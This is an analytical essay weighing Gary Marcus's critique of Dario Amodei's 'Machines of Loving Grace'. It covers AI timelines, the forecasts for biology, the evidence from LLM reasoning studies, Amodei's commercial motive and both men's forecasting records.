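# Gary Marcus's Critique of Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" as Hype

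## What Amodei claimed in "Machines of Loving Grace"

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how the world might look if very capable artificial intelligence (AI) arrives and everything goes well. Its central forecast is that such AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus regards such forecasts as hype, which here means a confident public forecast that goes beyond its evidence and benefits whoever makes it.

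Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He trained as a biophysicist, studied cancer cells at Stanford's medical school and led research at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He and six colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and he has long argued that large language models approximate the use of language without understanding it.

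A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Claude and ChatGPT run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most mental work, but definitions vary. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast with Amodei described it as "smarter than humans at just about everything". Amodei avoids the term, which he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage and "hype", and prefers "powerful AI".

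Amodei makes one claim about when powerful AI might arrive and another about what it would do for biology. The second claim is conditional on powerful AI arriving, so it could still be right if the AI came decades late. It could also be wrong if the AI came on time but biology continued at its old pace.

### Powerful AI and its date

Amodei defines powerful AI as a model, probably similar in form to the LLMs of 2024, with these properties:

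- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing, so that it can prove unsolved theorems or write a difficult codebase from scratch.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
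- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can take on separate tasks or work together as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarizes all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a high standard, and a system that proves new theorems but cannot manage a laboratory project for two weeks does not meet it.

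Amodei addressed the timing of powerful AI in one sentence, writing that it "could come as early as 2026" but that "there are also ways it could take much longer". He then put the question aside without arguing for 2026, asked the reader to assume that powerful AI would come reasonably soon, and spent the rest of the essay on the 5 to 10 years after that.

Amodei gave a rough argument for his timeline in an interview soon afterwards. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he says that models had climbed from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate and then towards a PhD in successive years. On SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks, the best score had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months. He said that eyeballing the rate of improvement would put powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, but he called this "totally unscientific" and thought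 a mild delay most likely. He said a shortage of data or chips could derail progress, and he still thought it possible that powerful AI would not arrive within a hundred years. He also predicted that people would quote the dates and drop the qualifications.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, repeats the definition of powerful AI word for word and again hedges on timing, saying it could be one to two years away or considerably further off. Anthropic had earlier cited "Machines of Loving Grace" for a firmer date than the essay gives.

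### Returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two opposing views of how fast a country of geniuses could change the world. The first is the Singularity, in which AI builds better AI and transforms everything within days. He thinks physical limits rule this out, because building hardware and running experiments on living things take time. The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add little, because social factors and a shortage of real-world data would limit it.

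On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said he was in some ways more sympathetic to this second view. He recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer revolution showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He also said that, as he understood it, the economist Tyler Cowen expected radical change to take 50 or 100 years. But in Amodei's experience with large companies and governments, a few people inside see what the technology can do, their competitors start to use it, and the resistance eventually gives way. This argument is about how organizations adopt AI and has little to do with how long experiments take. Amodei called his preference for 5 to 10 years an instinct and said he could easily see how he was wrong.

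To think about the pace in between, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it runs out of planes. Amodei similarly asks how much faster a task goes with more or better thinking and everything else held fixed, which he calls the returns to intelligence. Where these returns are low, other factors limit the pace, and he names five.

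One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence would not help them much, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Intrinsic complexity is the hardest of the five to picture. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so even a huge gain in computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the useful forecast by one week, and measuring it a hundred times more precisely extends it by two.

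Constraints from humans include laws, the requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and the behavior of governments. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although these technologies worked well. The final constraints are physical laws, such as the limit on travel faster than light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

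He expects all these limits except the physical laws to loosen with time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build instruments to collect the missing data, or make trials cheaper. In a footnote he says that powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than one might imagine because the other factors will determine how fast science advances.

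### The argument from biology

In biology, the main limits are data, the speed of experiments and complexity, and human constraints also apply during clinical trials. Animal experiments can take months, and human ones can take years or decades. Many biologists have therefore doubted that AI can do more than analyze existing data, and poor data will produce poor analysis.

Amodei's forecast depends on AI acting as a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, including designing experiments, running them through laboratory robots or telling people which ones to run, and inventing new methods of measurement. He says the most common misconception he meets on the subject is that AI would only analyze data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined a professor who used to have 50 graduate students and now has 1,000 AI ones. They read the literature, order equipment, check images for contamination,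 and hire a human assistant for whatever the machines in the lab cannot do. Later the roles reverse, and the AI systems lead the research.

Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries matter far more than the rest, and that many of these are tools for measuring or altering living things. His examples include CRISPR (a technique for editing genes), better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He guesses that about one such discovery is made each year and that together they "arguably" drive more than half of all progress in biology. He cites no source for either number. In the interview he put the total in the history of biology between the mid double digits and the low triple digits, which at one a year would cover roughly the past century.

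Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that talent sets the rate of these discoveries. Very few researchers make them, and the same people often make several, which suggests skill more than a long random search. Many of the discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for people to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began as scrappy efforts or afterthoughts, so a lack of money does not seem to have limited discovery. And many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so separate teams can pursue them at the same time.

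CRISPR is the best of this evidence, because for 25 years the missing step was for somebody to make the connection. mRNA vaccines support Amodei's argument less. He cites them as promising work that other scientists were slow to support, but that is a constraint from humans, and a cleverer inventor might have met the same indifference. Repeated success by the same people may also be partly due to better laboratories and easier funding.

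From this he concludes that powerful AI could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold. Ten a year for 5 to 10 years makes 50 to 100 discoveries, as many as would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. This is the arithmetic behind what he calls the "compressed 21st century", and it assumes that the rest of progress speeds up along with the discoveries. If major discoveries drove half of progress and the other half did not speed up, ten times as many discoveries would make progress as a whole only five and a half times faster. Amodei justifies the assumption by saying that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" the major discoveries, which is plausible over a century but harder to believe within five years.

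The footnotes do not supply a derivation either. In the one attached to the tenfold estimate, Amodei brainstorms things AI might discover, such as more selective forms of CRISPR, better cell therapies and enough control over stem cells to regrow tissue. He also mentions more specialized programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. He uses AlphaFold as his proof of principle too, though he grants that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. In another footnote, he adds that AI may choose experiments more cleverly, so that scientists learn more from each round.

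Amodei says he is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very skeptical of 100 years in one. The obstacle is the short time available rather than the average speed, which is at least as high in the first case. Experiments and new hardware involve delays that thinking cannot remove, and researchers need some minimum number of successive rounds to learn what they cannot deduce. A million copies of an AI can run many experiments at once, but they cannot make a mouse grow up faster, and in a single year too many things would have to work the first time.

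### Clinical trials

A new drug still has to go through human trials, which often take years. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows them down, but he blames much of the delay on drugs that don't work very well. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, and only a very large trial can reliably measure such a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also have a faster track for very effective drugs.

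His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in 9 months and, in his opinion, should have approved in about 2. He argues that trials can fit within 5 to 10 years if a very effective drug takes about a year in total, researchers develop many such drugs at once, and each needs only a few tries. He also hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will predict more accurately what happens in people. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked whether a trial that used to need 5,000 people, $100 million and a year of enrollment could need only 500 people and two months.

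The vaccines are a favorable example because the virus was spreading so fast that the trials could count enough infections within months. When a drug is meant to prevent a slow disease, researchers have to wait for the disease to develop, however well the drug works. Amodei accepts this for aging, which takes decades, so he wants biomarkers, measurable signs of aging that would show early whether a treatment is working.

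### The health predictions

Amodei bases his predictions for a compressed century on what human scientists could do unaided in the next 100 years. He estimates this mostly by extending the trends of the last 100. He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. As evidence, he cites the enormous advances of the 20th century and mRNA technology, which he says points the way towards "vaccines for anything". In a footnote, he makes an exception for fast-evolving diseases such as the drug-resistant strains found in hospitals.

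Amodei thinks AI could help reduce both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for some decades. At that pace they would fall 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, so a 95% reduction would also require better treatments. He is hopeful about drugs that stop cancers at an early stage. He also expects AI to make it affordable to tailor treatment to each cancer's genome, which doctors can already do at great expense. He thinks some rare and difficult cancers would probably persist.

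Alzheimer's disease shows no such trend. Scientists have found it very hard to work out the cause, but Amodei is optimistic because he thinks better measurement tools can solve this kind of problem. Once people understand the disease, he thinks there is a good chance that fairly simple interventions will prevent it, though existing damage may be very difficult to reverse.

The boldest prediction is a human lifespan of 150 years. Amodei reasons that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, and doubling it again gives 150. He adds that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The historical trend is weak support because the earlier gain came largely from preventing deaths in childhood, which medicine can do only once, while the next doubling would have to come from slowing aging itself. Amodei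 half concedes this in a footnote, saying this is one case where he is willing to look past the biological differences and trust the long-run curve. In another footnote, he notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts without knowing it yet.

On a timeline Amodei calls aggressive, all of this would happen 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. The essay's other four subjects are neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He is less confident about the last three than about biology.

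Amodei hedged a great deal. He said that the essay would unavoidably consist of guesses, that its list of health predictions was "not based on any rigorous methodology", and that a group of experts should write a better version. In the interview he allowed that he might be "spectacularly wrong about the whole thing". He also said that one reason he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits before was the risk of sounding like propagandists. But he worded his main forecast more firmly, writing that powerful AI, once it exists, "will allow us to compress" 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

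## Marcus's case that the essay is hype

Marcus does not appear to have written about "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024, when it came out. Two of his posts from that month deal with related matters. *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* discusses a study by Apple researchers and does not mention Amodei. The other, from October 30, is titled "An epidemic of weirdly precise AI butt facts", apparently meaning made-up figures. Mind Matters, in *AI analyst Gary Marcus calls out Elon Musk on AI hokum*, quotes only passages about Musk, who had said, without naming a measure, that AI was getting ten times better each year.

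Marcus makes his case mainly in two later posts on his Substack. Judging by the events they mention, both date from about March 2025. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, he quotes Amodei's October 2024 description of an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" that might arrive as early as 2026, and calls the idea "absurd beyond words". In *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, he criticizes Amodei's interviews and the journalists who conduct them.

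The Nobel post opens with an invented quotation, "We should stop training scientists now", on the grounds that AI will outdo Nobel laureates within three years. Marcus explains that it is a composite inspired by Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and the physicist Max Tegmark. He also writes that Amodei "promised" such an AI, which is stronger than the essay's "could". "Promised" fits Clark better, because he had told Politico of Anthropic's "notion" that systems matching or exceeding Nobel winners "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027.

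In December 2024, Marcus wrote that AGI "will come, just not soon", in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his reply to a critical article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. He doubts that more data and computing power will turn LLMs into AGI, so he expects it to need new ideas. He therefore disagrees with Amodei about when AGI will arrive and how it will be built.

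### Logic, causes and originality

Marcus's central argument is that Nobel-caliber science requires sound logic, reliable causal reasoning and originality, and that the AI of early 2025 had not mastered any of these. He points out that it still could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles. In the best-known one, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong pair alone together. In Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI's moral and technical shortcomings*, he says LLMs can get the standard version right because they match it to solutions that other people have written down, not because they work it out.

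Hardly anyone would deny that prize-winning research takes logic and originality. It is harder to show that AI's limits in March 2025 would persist into 2026 or 2027. In the Nobel post, Marcus says only that they are "not going to magically change next year". His real reason is a theory he has held since the late 1990s, that standard neural networks, the kind of program behind LLMs, do not reliably extend what they learn to cases unlike their training examples.

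In arithmetic, for example, someone who knows the rule for multiplying can apply it to numbers of any length, and so can a pocket calculator. LLMs make more multiplication errors as the numbers get longer, and Marcus notes that this was true even of o1, OpenAI's newest model in October 2024. He adds that o1 did well on small planning problems but much worse on large ones, and that LLMs break the rules of chess. He thinks the solution will probably have to include neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit variables and rules of ordinary programming.

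Many specialists share part of this view. Marcus cites a survey by AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI, in which more than 84% of respondents said that neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. But that answer doesn't specify a date, and it leaves room for an LLM that writes and runs a short program to do its multiplication, which already combines the two approaches. Marcus himself says that LLMs should be one tool in a hybrid system. So his theory is a stronger argument against an LLM alone than against the system Amodei defines, which can use any software that a remote worker can.

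Marcus also warns against treating a corrected mistake as a solved problem. In 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published questions that GPT-3, an early LLM, answered incorrectly. Later models answered them correctly, but by then the questions were presumably in the training data, so testing whether reasoning had improved would require different questions. Marcus says the general weaknesses in causal, physical and mathematical reasoning remained.

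### Apple's study of reasoning

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did that with GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, showing each eight worked examples before every question.

Other versions were harder. One problem is to find the price of a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The researchers added a third rate from the 25th minute, and then a 25% discount on bills over $10.

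The final test in "GSM-Symbolic" uses math problems with an added remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

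The percentages of correct answers for five of the models were:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct (Meta) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

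Changing the names and numbers lowered the best models' scores only slightly, and had a negligible effect on GPT-4o. Adding clauses sharply lowered the small models' scores but hardly affected o1-preview. The irrelevant remark lowered every score in the table by a wide margin. Replacing the eight worked examples with eight versions of the same problem that left out the remark generally did not restore the scores, although a few of the weaker models improved a lot.

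Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that LLMs do not reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Marcus concluded that there is "just no way" to build reliable agents on such a foundation. If he is right, this is a serious problem for Amodei's forecast, because powerful AI has to work alone for days or weeks. If a task takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and nobody catches the errors, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time.

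Later work has weakened the finding about names and numbers. The Apple team itself concedes in an appendix that the differences would not be statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated this part of the study on 20 of the models, using a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, and only 8 showed a significant change. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the Apple team had reported, and accounting for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the prompts in four ways, five of the eight models showed no significant change under any of the rewordings.

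They did not test OpenAI's models or the irrelevant remarks, so their criticism does not cover the largest drops. Those drops are open to a different objection, because a reader who learns that five kiwis were small may reasonably wonder why that was mentioned and guess that the small ones do not count. Some of the errors are harder to excuse. One problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

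The newest models in the study came out in September 2024, so the study is good evidence about the AI available when Amodei published his essay, but not about the AI of 2026. Apple's researchers later published a separate paper that tested newer "reasoning" models on puzzles, which Marcus discussed in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*.

### The last 20% and the forecasts that failed

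Even if AI could do most of what a scientist does, Marcus would expect the rest to take a long time. He cites what he calls the 80:20 rule: it is easy to build a demonstration that handles 80% of driving or of some scientific problem, but the last 20% is often extremely hard. He argues that Nobel-caliber science is much harder than driving, which engineers had still not reliably solved.

The comparison with driving is imperfect. A car that fails in rare situations can kill someone, so it is of little use until it handles nearly all of them. But a scientist can throw away nine bad hypotheses and keep the tenth, provided there is a quick way to tell them apart. In biology there often isn't, because the test may take a year of animal experiments. The rule is a reason to distrust a forecast that extends a curve of test scores, as Amodei's did when he eyeballed the rate of improvement, but it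 gives no number of years, so it cannot show that 2026 is wrong.

Marcus supports his case with earlier predictions about AI that he says failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Nine years later, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, AI had not replaced a single radiologist. In 2019 Elon Musk was "very confident" that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in little more than a year. Marcus wrote that this forecast had not "fared much better".

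Marcus chose these two famous examples because they failed. To estimate how often confident forecasts about AI come true, he would have to count the successes too. The radiology case is also more complicated than he suggests. Hinton's forecast was about how well software would perform, and a hospital might keep its radiologists for legal reasons or because they do more than read scans. The case does show that a prominent expert can be badly wrong about how soon a profession becomes unnecessary, which should lower anyone's confidence in a claim about replacing scientists.

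Marcus also criticizes Amodei's changing timeline. In August 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would be roughly at human level. Amodei replied that a model that seems like "a generally well-educated human" in an hour's conversation could come in two or three years, which meant 2025 or 2026. Marcus says that by early 2025 Amodei had quietly moved his forecast to 2026 or 2027, and that interviewers never asked about the earlier one.

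But the two forecasts are about different abilities. Passing for an educated person for an hour is much easier than outdoing Nobel winners in most fields, so a later date for the second is not necessarily a delay. Marcus's criticism of Amodei's confidence is stronger. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that the main thing that could prevent the first was a decision to slow down for safety, which Marcus took to imply that the technology itself was no obstacle. Amodei was more guarded when he spoke to Lex Fridman the following year.

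### Helping scientists or replacing them

Marcus expects AI to give human scientists "plenty of leverage", as databases and calculators did, and has no doubt that the AI of 2026 or 2027 will be valuable to future Nobel laureates. But he highly doubts that AI will "conceive of and execute" Nobel-caliber work on its own within a few years. His example is Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses. He considers it among the best work of its kind, but people still choose its research goals.

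This argument comes closest to the center of Amodei's essay, since the compressed century depends on AI doing everything a biologist does. But choosing the goals may be a small part of that work. Amodei's imagined professor with 1,000 AI graduate students still sets the direction at first, and research could speed up a great deal even so. Marcus would need to show that the parts of the job left to people limit how fast research can go. He does not try to, and he does not quantify the leverage he expects.

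He also worries about the effect of such forecasts on policy, and thought that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting program, would use them to justify cutting scientific institutions. This is a reason for Amodei to speak carefully, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. Marcus names no official who had used the argument. The essay also doesn't imply that a country should spend less on science, because if experiments limit progress in biology, a country of geniuses would need more laboratories.

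### Commercial interest

Hype, in the sense used here, must also benefit the person who spreads it. Marcus writes that Amodei has learned that "the way to get press is to say outrageous things". He adds that a skeptic might ask whether Amodei is "just trying to drive up the valuation of his company" by always hinting that AGI is two or three years away. His one piece of evidence that Amodei might not believe his own forecasts is that Anthropic was advertising many jobs for software engineers, although Amodei had recently said that AI would soon write nearly all code. This is awkward for Amodei but not conclusive, since a company may need engineers now whatever it expects later.

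In this post Marcus is writing about Amodei's interviews, but the press accused the essay itself of hype within a week. The Verge (2024) opened by remarking that anyone who wants to raise "ungodly amounts of money" had better have "some godly reasons". It noted that Anthropic was reportedly hoping to raise funds at a $40 billion valuation, and added that AI at the time could do none of what Amodei imagined. Sherwood News gave lower figures, reporting that Anthropic was valued at about $15 billion and was seeking to roughly double that. By both accounts, Anthropic was looking for investors when Amodei, its chief executive, published his 14,000-word essay on how much good AI could do.

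In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI would eliminate many office jobs, which Axios presented as a "white-collar bloodbath". CNN (2025) responded with a criticism similar to Marcus's, that "Amodei is a salesman" with an interest in making his product seem inevitable and frighteningly powerful.

Amodei's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims instead of taking them on trust. But he would have the same interest if his evidence were excellent, so the charge of hype depends on whether his claims go beyond the evidence. He called his own method for predicting the date "totally unscientific", which gives Marcus some support on that point.

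### What Marcus wrote about biology

Almost all of Marcus's objections are about when powerful AI will arrive. In these posts he does not discuss the compressed century, the tenfold rise in major discoveries, clinical trials or the speed of experiments. The Nobel post mentions biology only as one of the fields in which Amodei's AI would surpass a Nobel winner. Even if Marcus is right on every point, Amodei's conditional forecast for biology could still hold.

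One remark in his reply to Newton does bear on the essay's discussion of biology, although he was not writing about the essay. Marcus distinguishes AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein program Amodei uses as his proof of principle, from chatbots and other purely generative AI. He describes it as a combination of classical and generative AI, an approach that has attracted far less investment. On that view, AlphaFold's success is a reason to expect more from specialized hybrid systems, but little evidence of what a larger LLM could do in a laboratory. If he is right, biology might also speed up considerably without powerful AI.

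## Replies in defence of the essay, and where the two sides part

### Promise or possibility

Marcus wrote that Amodei had "promised" an AI smarter than a Nobel winner. The obvious defense is that Amodei's forecast was conditional. In the comments under a post by Marcus, one reader mocked an unnamed chief executive for saying that AI would cure cancer, solve poverty and bring world peace in 5 to 10 years. In December 2024, another reader replied that Amodei's 5 to 10 years start only once powerful AI exists, but still called the forecast "contentious".

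This reply is right about the essay, in which Amodei says the "clock starts counting" when powerful AI arrives. But it doesn't address Marcus's objection, which was to the predicted date of that arrival. Amodei and Anthropic changed their wording about the date several times in five months.

The October 2024 essay said only that powerful AI "could" arrive in 2026. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, took this as an admission that Amodei had no clear timeline. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he then told Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date, not necessarily the most likely one. He added that he "would certainly bet in favor of this decade".

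In January 2025, Amodei said on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos that it was "my guess" that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things, which is a different standard from outdoing Nobel winners. He told the Wall Street Journal the same week that he didn't know if it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer", according to Windows Central.

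Amodei also stated his claim about biology less precisely on the panel than in the essay. He said AI could bring 100 years of progress in five or ten "if we really get this AI stuff right", and that this might include a doubled lifespan. He mentioned that the enabling technology might be two or three years away, but did not say explicitly that the five or ten years would start after that. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* omitted the condition about getting AI right.

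On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In one passage, it wrote that powerful AI "could" arrive "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In another, it wrote without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. When Anthropic announced the submission, it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this to "Machines of Loving Grace", but the essay makes no such prediction. The only new evidence in the announcement was that the latest products from Anthropic and its rivals were more capable and worked more independently, which is weak support for so narrow a window.

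Marcus's word "promised" is unfair to the essay, but he was writing in about March 2025, and by then it fairly described some of what Anthropic was telling the government. Anyone who trusted Anthropic's own account of the essay would have come away with something close to Marcus's version.

### Doubts about the date from someone who expects powerful AI

In about November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6% in the organization's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He was assessing Anthropic's date, not replying to Marcus or defending him.

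He took Amodei's definition to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as false if AI obviously could do none of this by July 2027. Anthropic's confidence was unclear, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% and "could" suggests perhaps 25%. He guessed about 50%, and pointed out that a forecaster who gives something even odds will often be wrong without having been foolish.

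Greenblatt's main argument uses measurements by METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. He extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got tasks of 16 hours at a 50% success rate, or 3 hours at 80%. He then worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027. To meet that date, progress would have to be far faster than the trend, with AI making Anthropic's research engineers five times as productive by September 2026 and replacing them almost entirely by December.

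He thought the trend was open to question. It covered only a few years, and he had some sympathy for people who pointed out that AI had gone from almost no ability to do software work on its own to being fairly good at it in 18 months. But he expected the last part of automation to be slow, much as Marcus does with his 80:20 rule, and thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was automated.

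Greenblatt doubts that AI will progress as fast as Amodei predicts. He does not argue that LLMs lack logic or causal reasoning, and he thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years. One can therefore reject Amodei's date without accepting Marcus's theory of neural networks. Greenblatt's argument also works better against a specific year, because he compares the progress needed by that year with the progress so far.

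### Does motive count?

Amodei anticipated the suspicion that he was advertising months before Marcus accused him of chasing press coverage and a higher valuation. He worried about sounding like a propagandist, and wrote in the essay that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a traders' phrase for praising whatever you have invested in. This shows that he was aware of the problem, but he could have been aware of it and still been advertising.

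A chief executive's commercial interest in a forecast makes his endorsement weaker evidence for it, but the interest is not evidence that the forecast is wrong. Suppose you give a forecast a 10% chance of being right, and then a chief executive endorses it. Because optimism is good for business, he would endorse it nine times in ten if it were right and six times in ten if it were wrong. Your estimate should then rise to only about 14%. If he would endorse a wrong forecast just one time in ten, your estimate should rise to 50%.

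Amodei's interest matters more for judging his date than for judging his claims about biology. He has published little argument for 2026 or 2027, so people who believe that date are mostly trusting his judgment and whatever he has seen inside Anthropic. He has published his reasons for expecting faster biology, and a biologist can check them without trusting him. His interest might still have influenced which examples he picked, such as the COVID-19 vaccines.

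Some critics reject the essay without questioning Amodei's honesty. The blog Programmable Mutter grants his "evident sincerity" but argues that he confuses artifice with intelligence, so that his engineering "ends in a kind of magic". But sincerity does not rule out hype, since people can honestly believe forecasts that benefit them.

Some people cite Amodei's warnings as a sign of good faith. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that Anthropic has a "duty to warn the world" and that he feels obliged to talk about risks because the benefits could be so great. A company that only wanted sales might keep quiet about the dangers. But CNN complained that frightening power is a selling point, so the warnings are consistent with both good faith and marketing.

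Amodei's spending is better evidence of how certain he is about his timeline. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports his warning that if a company's forecasts of AI growth are off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt". The warning is about growth rather than the arrival of powerful AI, but his caution is what we would expect from someone who regards his own timeline as uncertain. It fits the essay's "could" better than the "we expect" on Anthropic's website.

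### Whose record is worse?

How a forecaster responds when a forecast fails also shows his motives. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

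In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt used Amodei's statements and conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic added to its software. Counting single-use scripts might bring the share closer to 90%. He concluded that the forecast had probably failed and that Amodei had not clearly said so.

Greenblatt called this "some evidence" that Amodei makes "hype-y" predictions. He wrote that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate AI progress and to say its predictions were basically right. The failure to admit a mistake worried him more than the mistake itself, because Anthropic's safety plans depend on people believing what it says about its models. His criticism supports the charge of hype better than the job advertisements Marcus cited. But Greenblatt also found that people often misquote Amodei,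 for example by dropping the "may". He guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. If so, Amodei's forecast was several months too early even for his own company.

Marcus's critics have told him directly that his record is worse. In January 2020 he published a set of easy problems that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had failed, and called its failures a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. GPT-4 then solved most of the 15 problems he had published as beyond GPT-3.

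In early 2025, Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for a table of the American states with their population, area and income. It left some states out, and it made mistakes when he asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. He described the belief in AGI as an example of "the madness of crowds". A critic gave the table request to o1, which OpenAI was already selling for $20 a month, and it listed all 50 states. It also seemed to count the vowels in their names correctly.

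In his December 2024 reply to Casey Newton, Marcus had already answered this kind of criticism by saying that the general weaknesses remained and that the old questions were presumably in the training data. Training data could explain GPT-4's success with the 2020 list, but not o1's success with questions he asked after its release. But listing states and counting vowels are poor tests of causal reasoning. Apple's researchers wrote new problems, and irrelevant remarks still misled o1-preview. The critic who tested o1 agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well.

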